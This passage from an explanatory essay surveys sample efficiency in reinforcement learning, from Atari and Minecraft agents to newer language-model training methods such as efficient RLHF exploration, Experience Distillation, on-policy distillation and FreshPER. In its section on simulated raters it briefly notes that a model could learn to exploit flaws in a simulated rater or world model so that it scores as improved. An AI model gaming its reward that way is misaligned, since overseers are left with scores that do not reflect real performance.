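Further gains are also taking more computation. When Feigenbaum and colleagues enlarged BBF's network from 39 million to about 210 million weights, its interquartile mean score fell from 0.84 to 0.72. Spreading a similar number of weights over five largely separate networks and averaging their estimates raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96, a 14% improvement, but took about eight times as many processor-hours.

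Seven years of work on a benchmark designed to reward sample efficiency produced one large jump, which came from improving a known method. Scores have plateaued, but that doesn't prove that learning from two hours of play is near its limit. The games with the lowest scores mostly need better exploration, and researchers may have moved on to other problems.

### Minecraft and the change of unit

Minecraft is a harder test because a player must complete a long series of tasks, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe, before mining a diamond. Skilled people need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3, the agent from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to collect diamonds without human demonstrations or a hand-designed series of lessons. It learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined sequences of play. The same settings worked for Atari and robot control.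 DreamerV3 still practiced for up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds in 2025 without practising in the game. Researchers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the agent then practised only inside that model. It used about a hundredth as much recorded play as an earlier OpenAI agent, but it found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts. Because Dreamer 4 took no steps in the game itself, its sample efficiency in environment steps is infinite, but it is far less efficient than a person when measured in hours of human play. The result is an impressive use of recorded experience, but it can't simply be added to the Atari trend, which uses a different unit.

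### Why language models kept the older algorithms

The Atari methods transferred fairly well to other simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues' agent beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, 40 of which involved controlling simulated bodies and machines, although its lead narrowed when all the agents had more data. Companies train language models differently, mainly with PPO, which dates from 2017, and related methods such as GRPO. None of these methods plans with a world model or reuses old experience hundreds of times. Ross Taylor, who has led research on reasoning models, told the newsletter Interconnects that the best open research since DeepSeek's R1 had consisted of simple changes to GRPO.

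Eugene Vinitsky, a professor at New York University, argues that the way researchers test algorithms is holding reinforcement learning back (Vinitsky 2026, *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*). In his view, hardly anyone cares about Atari scores for their own sake. A paper on Atari matters only if its method also works on some other problem, which isn't known in advance. Readers have no agreed way to judge from the scores whether it will, so they remember the idea and ignore the numbers. PPO has already worked in games, robotics and language models, so an engineer with a new problem can expect it to work again and has little reason to risk an alternative.

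On this account, an algorithm spreads when it comes with a famous success. Vinitsky gives GRPO, distributional methods and tree search as examples, and suggests that some may be worse than the alternatives outside the problem that made them famous. Computer vision avoided this difficulty because its main benchmark, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, resembled the problems people wanted to solve. Researchers could instead test every reinforcement learning method on a very large number of tasks, but that would be expensive, since even 50 repetitions may not be enough to show that one algorithm is better than another. The results also might not apply to the next real problem.

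This explanation is persuasive for academic research but less so for the largest AI companies, which can test new algorithms directly on the models they sell and would profit from better ones. If EfficientZero's methods made language models learn ten times faster, at least one company would probably have found out by now, though it might not have published the result.

Another possible explanation is that Atari methods save frames by using more computation per frame, whereas the main resource needed for a language model's attempt is usually the computation that generates it. Running a real command can also take less computation than predicting its output with a large neural network, so a world model would save a coding agent little. Language models also learn poorly from data generated by much earlier versions of themselves, which limits how much past data can be reused in training.

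If poor evaluation is the main obstacle, a much better algorithm may already be in the literature, and one convincing demonstration could lead to its wide use within months. If cost is the main obstacle, companies will adopt more sample-efficient methods gradually, as they train agents on tasks where each attempt takes days or uses real equipment.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a broader pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtook those programs.

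The essay is a warning about writing prior knowledge into a program by hand, which is one obvious way to improve sample efficiency. In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues built a program with ready-made notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned simple Atari-style games about as quickly as people do. But someone has to write such a prior, and nobody has extended this one to software engineering or mathematics. A pretrained language model gets a broader prior from text, but pretraining takes an enormous amount of data and computation.

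Sutton's lesson is compatible with learning from little experience. MuZero's search and BBF's repeated updates are both general methods that use computation to learn more from each sample. As computation gets cheaper and useful experience gets scarcer, his argument would favour such methods.

The bitter lesson is compatible with both continuing today's methods and breaking with them, and its followers disagree about what comes next. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* predicts that robotics will follow language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulators. Sutton rejects much of this approach. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that keep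 learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations.

### Four wider shifts

Computer vision's switch to deep networks was the most abrupt of the recent shifts. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet's five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. The winning error rate had fallen by less than three percentage points the year before. By 2014, nearly every competitor used deep convolutional networks. The core method was more than 20 years old, but researchers had lacked a large collection of labelled images and processors fast enough to train on them. Larger and deeper networks brought further gains. The computation needed to match AlexNet also fell, halving every 16 months according to an estimate Dorner cites.

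The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in a Google paper in June 2017 and replaced the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design in most language research within about two years. Its advantage was less obvious at first than AlexNet's. Gundlach and colleagues examined that advantage in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold gain.

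Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation, while many other innovations gave about the same benefit at every size. When the researchers extrapolated to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

A small experiment can therefore make a revolutionary method look like a minor improvement, so the first paper on the next such method may attract little attention. Much of the gain arrives only as companies build bigger models, which may take years. The 6,930-fold figure measures computation rather than samples, and depends heavily on which model sizes one compares. Since 2017, several newer designs have matched transformers, but none has clearly replaced them. Vedder attributes most later progress in language models to training objectives, data and scale.

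Pretraining before reinforcement learning has improved sample efficiency more than any other shift. *The Paradigm* (jbetker, 2025) describes it as the common pattern behind AlphaGo, AlphaStar, ChatGPT and several other breakthroughs. The system learns from a large body of existing data, and reinforcement learning then directs that knowledge towards a goal. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI Five, which is on the blog post's list but learned Dota 2 by playing against itself, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which did better without human games. Even with pretraining, some systems need a lot of practice. AlphaStar learned to imitate human StarCraft players and still needed thousands of years' worth of practice games.

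Without pretraining, however, language models would not have learned from reinforcement learning at all, so the saving in episodes is too large to measure. The change took several years. AlphaGo appeared in 2016, the first language models with this kind of general pretraining in 2018, and ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The benefits of pretraining grew with scale throughout this period. Current models already have this saving, so a new method would have to improve on them.

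The spread of RLVR was faster. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. The next month, OpenAI released o1, which solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition where the company's previous leading model had solved 12%. DeepSeek published a working recipe in January 2025. By March, according to jbetker, many leading laboratories were investing in general reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming, research and computer use. Before the end of the year, RLVR was a standard part of training leading models.

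The algorithms were old here too. Policy gradients date from the early 1990s, and PPO was seven years old. But by then base models had become good enough to succeed sometimes, and companies had a reason to look for a new source of improvement. Ord notes in the Oxford AIGI version of his essay that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4 and was soon retired.

| Shift | Size of the gain | From turning point to wide use | Did it grow with scale? |
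|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for vision | Errors fell from 26% to 15% in one competition | About 2 years | Yes |
| Transformers | Small at first, probably over 100-fold in computation for the largest models | About 2 years | Yes, strongly |
| Pretraining before reinforcement learning | From almost no learning to useful learning on many tasks | About 6 years | Yes |
| RLVR | From 12% to 74% on a mathematics competition | About 1 year | Yes, with diminishing returns |

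Only pretraining clearly improved sample efficiency at least tenfold across many tasks. RLVR greatly improved what models could do, but it used a very large number of attempts. In all four cases, the main ideas were public before most people recognized their importance. People were usually surprised by how well a known method worked once data, computation or a better starting model became available. An existing sample-efficient method could cause a similar surprise.

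### How often breakthroughs come without warning

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, and found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth at once. They include nuclear weapons, an unusually large steamship and a new class of superconductors. Large jumps do happen, but these results overstate how common they are in a typical technology, because the group deliberately examined trends that seemed likely to contain them.

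AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, which is a high standard in a field that moves quickly. At the doubling times Dorner found for Atari, ten years of progress multiplies sample efficiency by 100 to 4,000. A sudden tenfold gain would be worth only three to five years, so it wouldn't appear in the survey. The rarity of jumps in the survey is therefore good evidence against a sudden thousandfold gain in sample efficiency, but much weaker evidence against a tenfold one.

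Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that extremely valuable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years. If a method is worth billions of dollars, many people will be looking for it. Someone will probably find a crude version first, and it will be useful enough to attract investment. Progress may then be fast, but others will see it coming. A small group could leap far ahead only if everyone else had missed both the method and its less effective precursors.

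Byrnes, who expects a brain-like algorithm to bring such a leap, agrees that leaps of this kind are rare but offers some counterexamples. The bowling-pin-shaped "torpedo" baseball bat came into wide use only in 2025, though makers could have produced it long before. Suitcases went without wheels for decades. Bitcoin appeared in 2009 but needed no new technology. Nuclear chain reactions are arguably a fourth case.

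The bat and the suitcase are weak comparisons, because few people were working on either and the rewards were small next to those for better AI. Nuclear physics is closer, since able scientists were competing and the stakes were very high. Enrico Fermi's group split uranium atoms in 1934 without realizing it, and the field overlooked the evidence for more than four years until, at the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin recognized what was happening. Once the discovery was public, physicists in several countries saw its importance within weeks, but the first reactor took nearly four more years.

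One critic of Byrnes's views acknowledges that his case is stronger if the missing algorithm needed hardware that has only recently become affordable. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, a rough estimate for a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost about $30,000 by 2030. Researchers couldn't have run many such experiments ten years earlier, so their failure to find the algorithm is weaker evidence against his case than it seems. The critic still thought that this argument alone shouldn't raise the chance of human-level AI through such an algorithm within ten years above about 25%.

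The shifts in machine learning since 2012 provide a more direct but very uncertain base rate. If pretraining is the only tenfold improvement in sample efficiency across many tasks in those 14 years, and such shifts arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of another within five years is about 30%. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, so a standard 95% interval for that chance runs from about 1% to 86%. The count also depends on judgement, since including the methods behind EfficientZero as a second shift would raise the estimate to about 50%, while excluding pretraining because it spread too gradually would leave no examples. The state of the candidate methods is therefore more informative than the count.

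## New ways to train language models on fewer attempts

Several methods published since late 2025 keep today's language models and change only how they learn from experience. Some ask human raters more informative questions, some learn from the text an environment returns as well as the reward, and some reuse old episodes that ordinary training would discard. Researchers report gains of about tenfold or more for three of these methods, but they measure the gains in different units: human labels, whole episodes and computation.

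### Asking raters more useful questions

To make a chatbot suit human tastes, a company usually asks people to compare pairs of answers. It trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict people's choices, then uses the scores as the reward for training the language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the simplest version, offline RLHF, the company collects every comparison before training starts. Many of the comparisons are then of little use, because some pairs are nearly identical and because the language model, as it improves, soon stops giving the kind of answer that people compared.

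Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that addresses both problems. It works through requests in batches of 64:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each request, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model with 100 small extra networks makes 100 separate estimates of the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other.
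3. The rater sees only the pair on which those estimates vary most.
4. The rater's choices update the reward model and the extra networks. The reward model then updates the language model before the next batch.

The 100 networks start from different random weights, and each has a random component that never changes. Their predictions therefore tend to differ on answers unlike any that raters have judged, and to match where existing labels make the better answer clear. If all 100 give a 50% chance that the first of two answers is better, they rate the answers as equally good, and a label would add little information. If half give 10% and half give 90%, a label helps to show which half is right. For a request to identify the sentiment of a remark about drinking water, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and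 "Neutral". The extra networks add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

In earlier attempts to update the language model continually, performance rose and then collapsed. The training signal for an answer is normally p − ½, where p is the estimated chance that a rater prefers that answer to the alternative. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this signal, which prevented the collapse in their experiments.

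With a Gemma model of 9 billion weights, fewer than 20,000 labels produced the same win rate against the starting model as 200,000 labels did with offline RLHF. This is a measured gain of more than tenfold, compared with the two to five times reported in earlier work on choosing comparisons. But offline RLHF is a weak baseline. The older approach of collecting fresh comparisons from the improved model, done here every 25,600 labels, also did much better, so the gain over good existing practice is smaller than tenfold.

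### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels would do the work of 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^−b

Here a and b are fitted constants, and a larger b means faster improvement. The gain grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₀ − 1), where b₁ is the value of b for the new method and b₀ is the value for offline RLHF. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₀. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230.

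The projection for the new method extends only five times beyond the data, while the one for offline RLHF extends 5,000 times beyond it. Nobody knows whether the offline RLHF curve keeps the same shape that far. If it levels off earlier, no number of labels would let offline RLHF catch up, and the calculated gain would be infinite, mainly because the old method had stopped improving. The 1,000-fold figure therefore supports running a larger experiment but little else.

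Even the measured gain relied on labels from a simulated rater instead of people. This rater was a reward model based on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It converts scores into choices with the same formula that the learner's own reward model assumes, but real people may not fit that formula as well. The simulated rater also determined the final win rates, so if the language model had learned to exploit a flaw in it, that would have counted as an improvement.

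The new method needs a tenth as many labels as offline RLHF but only about 20% fewer episodes, if each answer counts as an episode. As Asghari and colleagues describe it, the method generates about 32 answers per label, 16 to the labelled request and 16 to another request that it uses only for training. That makes about 640,000 answers for 20,000 labels. Offline RLHF generates about four answers per label, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels. The new method is useful when expert judgement is expensive, but it does little for a coding agent whose rewards come from a test program.

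### Learning from the record of past attempts

When a coding agent fails, it leaves a long record of commands, error messages and test results. Policy gradient methods use little of this record beyond the final reward. In-context learning uses much more of it, but the model doesn't retain what it learned after the context ends.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, move such lessons into the weights. Their method, Experience Distillation, has four steps:

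1. The model attempts a task several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in the prompt.
2. A preprocessing step condenses the record.
3. A copy of the model, called the teacher, goes back to each decision in the record. With the condensed record in its prompt, it reasons at length and writes what it would do now.
4. Training makes the original model, the student, more likely to make those improved decisions without the record.

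In symbols, the student minimizes

−Σₜ log π(a′ₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the history up to step t and a′ₜ is the teacher's new decision at that step. Nobody has to carry out the new decisions, so steps 2 to 4 need no further contact with the environment. The teacher has the benefit of hindsight, because it knows how the attempts turned out.

Gou and colleagues at Monash University and the Chinese company ByteDance tested the method with in-house models on 749 programming tasks and six text adventure games.

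| Method | Programming tasks solved in one attempt | Average game score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Imitating the record directly | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| No training, but with the record in the prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |

Reinforcement learning scored lower than Experience Distillation despite using 9.6 times as many attempts on the programming tasks (with PPO) and 57.2 times as many on the games (with GRPO). The second ratio somewhat overstates the difference because it counts all 448 of GRPO's attempts per game, though GRPO reached its best score after 240. Counting only the first 240 gives a ratio of about 31. However, Experience Distillation might have matched the reinforcement learning scores with fewer attempts than it used, which would make both ratios larger.

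Direct imitation of the records did badly, probably because they are full of mistakes. Experience Distillation keeps the situations that the mistakes led to but replaces the decisions. It also uses far more information than a reward provides. The average programming record contains 82,400 tokens, though many of them are useless.

The main weakness of these results is that the model was tested on the same tasks it had practised. Every programming record ended with an accepted fix, so the teacher had access to a working solution when it wrote the training data. PPO also practised on the test tasks, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the test can't distinguish programming skill from memory of particular repairs. On 494 programming tasks that the model had not practised, Experience Distillation nearly doubled the share solved in one attempt, from 4.6% to 8.8%. The improvement held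 for unfamiliar code repositories too, but it was a gain of 4 percentage points, compared with 46 on the practised tasks.

The gains can accumulate, at least over a few rounds. In a separate test on six games, Gou and colleagues repeated the cycle five times, with four attempts per game in each cycle, and discarded the old record after each one. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after 20 attempts per game.

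The method uses extra computation to make do with few attempts. When the teacher wrote 16 times as many training sequences from the same programming records, the student kept 65% of the improvement that comes from having the record in context, up from 32%. The larger set of sequences came to about 170 million tokens, nearly three times the length of the records. Gou and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation.

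The researchers also let the teacher continue for more than one decision, with a language model simulating the environment's replies, but results were worse on average. In one game, the teacher tried singing after the simulated environment rejected a command to dance but still awarded ten points for it.

### Feedback on every token

The shortage of information in a pass-or-fail reward is less of a problem if a better model can comment on every token. In on-policy distillation, which Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, presented for Thinking Machines, the student model writes its own answer. A stronger teacher model then reads the answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the total difference

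Σₜ KL( π_student(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where y is the student's answer and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. An answer of 10,000 tokens thus receives 10,000 separate corrections. And because the student wrote the answer, the corrections apply to its own mistakes. Ordinary imitation of a teacher's answers rarely shows a student how to recover from an error that the teacher would not have made.

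According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, a student model reached 70% on AIME with 1,800 processor-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning, a tenfold reduction in computation. The method requires a teacher that already has the skill, so it reduces the computation needed to pass a skill on, but not to discover it.

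Others have since used the method on larger models. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a trial on a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, using one machine with eight processors. The student learned to reason more briefly, as the teacher did, without getting worse at its tasks. The trial shows that the method works at this size, but not that it reduces the number of attempts needed.

Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) proposes using one model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher also gets the correct solution, so the teacher's probabilities reflect information that the student lacks. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to textual feedback, giving the teacher, for example, the error message from a failed program. This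 suits coding agents well, since most of their failures come with some explanation.

In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemini model to write instructions for a larger model that stayed fixed. Before each new try, they showed the small model some past instructions, along with their scores and written criticisms of the resulting mistakes. The criticisms made training converge up to 2.4 times faster but improved the final results only modestly.

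Self-distillation can also fail. Gou and colleagues tried an on-policy version of Experience Distillation, in which the student made the decisions and the teacher, with the record in its prompt, corrected them token by token. On two games, this version kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the improvement available in context, while the standard version kept 96.7% and 98.4%. They think a student without the record almost never tries the moves that the record recommends, so the teacher cannot reinforce them. This is a familiar problem, in which a learner must already succeed sometimes in order to improve. Standard Experience Distillation avoids it by training the student on the teacher's decisions instead of its own.

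Self-distillation can also make models that already reason at length less accurate. In tests of five such models on competition mathematics, learning from a teacher with extra information reduced accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, and the harm grew with the amount of extra information the teacher had. A teacher that is given the answer has little need to explore or double-check, and a student that copies its confidence may stop doing so even though it still needs to. Whether self-distillation helps therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

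### Why ordinary replay fails with language models

Prioritized experience replay refines DQN's method by replaying the most surprising or consequential stored experiences more often. Language models are mostly trained without replay, even though generating episodes often takes more than 70% of the training time for agents.

The difficulty is that a language model changes quickly. To learn correctly from an old episode, training has to weight it by the ratio

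ρ = π_new(episode) / π_old(episode)

which is the probability that the current policy would produce the episode, divided by the probability under the policy that did produce it. These ratios multiply over the tokens. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher, ρ is about 21,000. A few episodes then receive enormous weights and the rest count for almost nothing.

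*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) expresses this loss as an effective sample size. If D is the KL divergence between the two policies, n old episodes are worth at most n·e^(−D) fresh ones. At D = 3, that is less than 5% of n. Ordinary prioritized replay worsens the problem because old episodes can keep a high priority long after they have stopped being useful.

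Their remedy, FreshPER, makes the priority fall with age:

priority = |R| · e^(−Δ/τ)

R is the episode's reward, Δ is the number of training steps since the model produced the episode, and τ is a constant that sets the rate of decay. With τ = 500, the priority halves about every 350 steps. After each update on fresh episodes, FreshPER makes two more updates on stored episodes. The table gives each method's best score during training.

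| Task | Model size (billions of weights) | No replay | Ordinary prioritized replay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 7 | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 7 | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban box puzzle, simple | 0.5 | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban box puzzle, hard | 0.5 | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| Frozen lake, in text | 0.5 | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
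| Frozen lake, in images | 3 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 3 | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

FreshPER had the best score on all seven tasks, but three of the gains were large and four were small or modest. On the simple Sokoban puzzle, where scores run from −1 to 3, its score rose from 37% to 83% of the full range. Ma and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 367%, but that percentage means little because zero has no special significance on this scale. Ordinary replay, with the same number of extra updates, did worse than no replay, so extra computation alone can't explain the gains.

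These differences in peak score don't translate directly into episodes saved. FreshPER makes three updates per round of fresh episodes instead of one, which gives a rough estimate of the savings. If stored episodes were as useful for training as fresh ones, it would need about a third as many fresh episodes. It could save more where training without replay collapses, as happened on the simple Sokoban puzzle.

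The rate of decay also needs tuning. On the simple Sokoban puzzle, the score fell from 2.30 with τ = 500 to 1.50 with τ = 1,000, and training failed completely with τ = 1,500. On the text version of the frozen lake, τ = 1,000 worked best. Replay gave no real benefit on an easy navigation task or on school mathematics that the model had nearly mastered. Ma and colleagues have not tested models with 70 billion weights or more, which could need a quite different rate of decay.

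### Which results pass the tenfold test

None of these methods yet meets the standard for a paradigm shift, which is a tenfold gain in sample efficiency that comes from a new kind of method and holds across many tasks and in bigger models.

| Method | Largest measured gain | What it saves | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient exploration | Over 10 times | Human labels | Simulated raters, one model size, weak baseline |
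| Experience Distillation | 9.6 times on programming, 57.2 on games | Whole attempts | Small improvement on new tasks |
| On-policy distillation | 10 times | Computation | Needs a teacher that already has the skill |
| FreshPER | No direct measurement | Episodes | Models of at most 7 billion weights |

Experience Distillation comes closest. Its saving on programming is just under tenfold, but it reached a score almost three times as high as PPO's, so the saving at equal performance is probably larger. The method also differs substantially from learning by reward alone, although in-context learning and distillation both existed before. A tenfold saving on tasks that neither method had practised would be more convincing. The improvement from 4.6% to 8.8% doesn't show whether the model mainly learned to program better or to remember what it did.

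The best evidence from large-scale use points to a smaller gain. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-3-Super model partly with a method that nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on SWE-bench with a quarter as many agent turns. Amazon is working on the problem too. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists stable and sample-efficient reinforcement learning among four core problems, and *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026) offers five lessons on learning more from each training run. Companies may well have better unpublished methods.

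### Would the gains multiply?

Two tenfold gains combine into a hundredfold gain only if they reduce the same quantity and remove different kinds of waste. Efficient exploration reduces the number of labels needed, while Experience Distillation reduces the number of attempts. A company that used both might need a tenth of the labels and a tenth of the attempts, but not a hundredth of either.

Experience Distillation and FreshPER both reduce the number of episodes needed, but their savings overlap because both extract more from stored episodes. Once a model has learned from a stored episode, replaying it adds less. If one method cuts the number of episodes tenfold and the other threefold, the combined reduction would be at most 30-fold, and probably less, unless one method makes the other more effective.

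Other combinations work in sequence. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, argue that a single reward per answer is most useful for a model that can explore and find better behavior, and that a teacher's token-by-token feedback is better for compressing what the exploration found. The total number of episodes is then the sum of both stages, so efficiency gains in each stage don't multiply. If exploration takes 10,000 episodes and passing the result to another model takes 1,000, making the second stage ten times more efficient reduces the total from 11,000 to 10,100, or by about 8%. The reduction becomes large only if many models learn from the same exploration.

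Choosing better problems and learning more from each attempt are the most promising approaches to combine, because they are largely separate. Asghari and colleagues suggest extending their method to choose the requests as well as the answers, and to train agents. In their survey, Yu and colleagues also recommend coordinating how training data is selected, compressed and generated, but they point out that an example's value depends on what the model can already do. Faster learning changes which problems are worth practising, so a selection rule tuned for slow learning may lead to poor choices.

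Instead of reducing the number of attempts, companies can make each one cheaper and faster. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a research agent with 4 billion weights on a simulated search engine instead of the live web. This cut the bill for searches from $4,548 to $17.52 and the waiting time per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. The agent did as well on the live web as one trained there. When a simulator is this good, companies gain much less from reducing the number of attempts.

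## World models, continual learning and learning rules found by machines

The methods in the previous section keep the present recipe, in which a language model learns from text, then from attempts at tasks, and stops learning when a company releases it. Other researchers want to replace parts of that recipe by having agents practise inside a learned world model, keep learning while they work, or follow a learning rule that a computer discovered. These proposals could bring larger gains than refinements can, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from games and robotics.

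### Practising in imagination

With a world model of its commands and tests, the coding agent could train by repeating four steps:

1. **Observe.** The agent works in the real environment for a while and stores what it did and what happened.
2. **Update the model.** Training adjusts the world model until its predictions fit the stored record.
3. **Imagine.** Starting from real situations, the policy proposes actions and the world model supplies the consequences, including the reward.
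4. **Improve the policy.** Reinforcement learning makes the actions that paid off in imagination more likely. The new policy then goes back to the real environment, where it often exposes errors in the model.

Only the first step uses environment samples, and many imagined situations can start from each real one. This works well in games. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compared agents after 2.5 million actions in each Atari game. DreamerV3, which uses this loop, had a mean human-normalized score of 3.74, against 1.08 for Rainbow and 0.25 for DQN. The study's agent, which combines the representations of a world model with model-free learning, scored 2.54. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to predict the game, even without imagined practice.

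A world model's main weakness is that its errors accumulate. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and one mistake makes every later step wrong. Then 86% of imagined 15-step sequences are correct, but only 37% of 100-step sequences and about one in 23,000 1,000-step sequences are. Dreamer agents imagine only about 15 steps at a time and use a learned estimate of the reward after that. Training also pushes the policy towards situations where the model overestimates reward, as in the simulated game that awarded points for a forbidden dance. When the agent plays the real game, it soon returns to that situation and uses the result to correct the model.

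Driving has some of the same advantages. A car has few controls, most dangers develop within seconds, and companies can check predictions against huge collections of recordings. In 2023 the British company Wayve trained a model, GAIA-1, on 4,700 hours of London driving, and it could generate video of what would follow from a given steering command. Engineers can use such models to simulate near-collisions without endangering anyone.

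Open-ended work is much harder to model accurately. A world model for an office agent would have to predict how a colleague answers an email, what an unfamiliar program does, and whether a customer is still satisfied three weeks later. Few recordings show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In science, predicting the result of an experiment may require the knowledge that the experiment is meant to provide. Long tasks are also a problem. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates scenes that a user can walk through, but keeps them consistent for only a few minutes.

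Investors are betting on general world models anyway. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reported on a company founded by former members of the Genie team. Other companies avoid the prediction problem by building the practice environment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describes one that makes simulated workplaces for training agents.

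Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs, argues that a world model should predict an abstract summary of the next situation, leaving out details that don't matter, instead of trying to predict every pixel. His group at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan movements for robot arms that picked up and placed objects in two laboratories, neither of which had supplied training data. That is very little robot experience, but the tasks were short and the model had already learned a great deal from video.

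### Planning in longer steps

Imagined sequences can reach further if each step covers more time. An option is a course of action that runs until some condition holds, such as "reproduce the bug" or "walk to the door". It consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. The option's model predicts only where the agent will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. The learning target then looks much like DQN's:

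Q(s, o) = E[ R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

Here o is the option, k is the number of steps it takes, R is the discounted reward during those steps, s′ is the situation when it ends, and the maximum is over the next options o′.

Suppose the coding agent needs 48 actions to fix a bug and gets a reward only at the end. If each pass over the experience carries information about the reward back by one action, the first action benefits after 48 passes. If the actions are grouped into four options of 12 actions each, four passes are enough. Options also make search easier. With ten choices at each point, there are 10⁴⁸ sequences of actions but only 10,000 sequences of options. If every prediction is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is 96% for four predictions and 62% for 48, though predicting the result of a long option may well be harder than predicting the result of one action.

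All this assumes that the agent already has the right options. Sutton, Precup and Singh defined options in a 1999 paper and tested them in a simulated building with four rooms. Planning with one option for each doorway spread information room by room instead of square by square, but they had designed those options by hand. When agents learn options from reward alone, the options often shrink to single actions, or one option ends up performing the whole task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) is an example of continuing research on this problem.

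An agent also needs experience to learn each option, so options save samples only if many tasks share them. They may add less to language models than to robots, because pretraining already gives language models useful large steps. For example, "run all the tests" is a single action for a coding agent, and the agent can roughly predict what it will achieve.

### Oak Lab's programme

Sutton wants agents to find their own options. In July 2026, he and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's company, and founded Oak Lab. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas (quoted in Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). In November the lab announced an investment of undisclosed size, co-led by Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners (*Richard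 Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, 2026).

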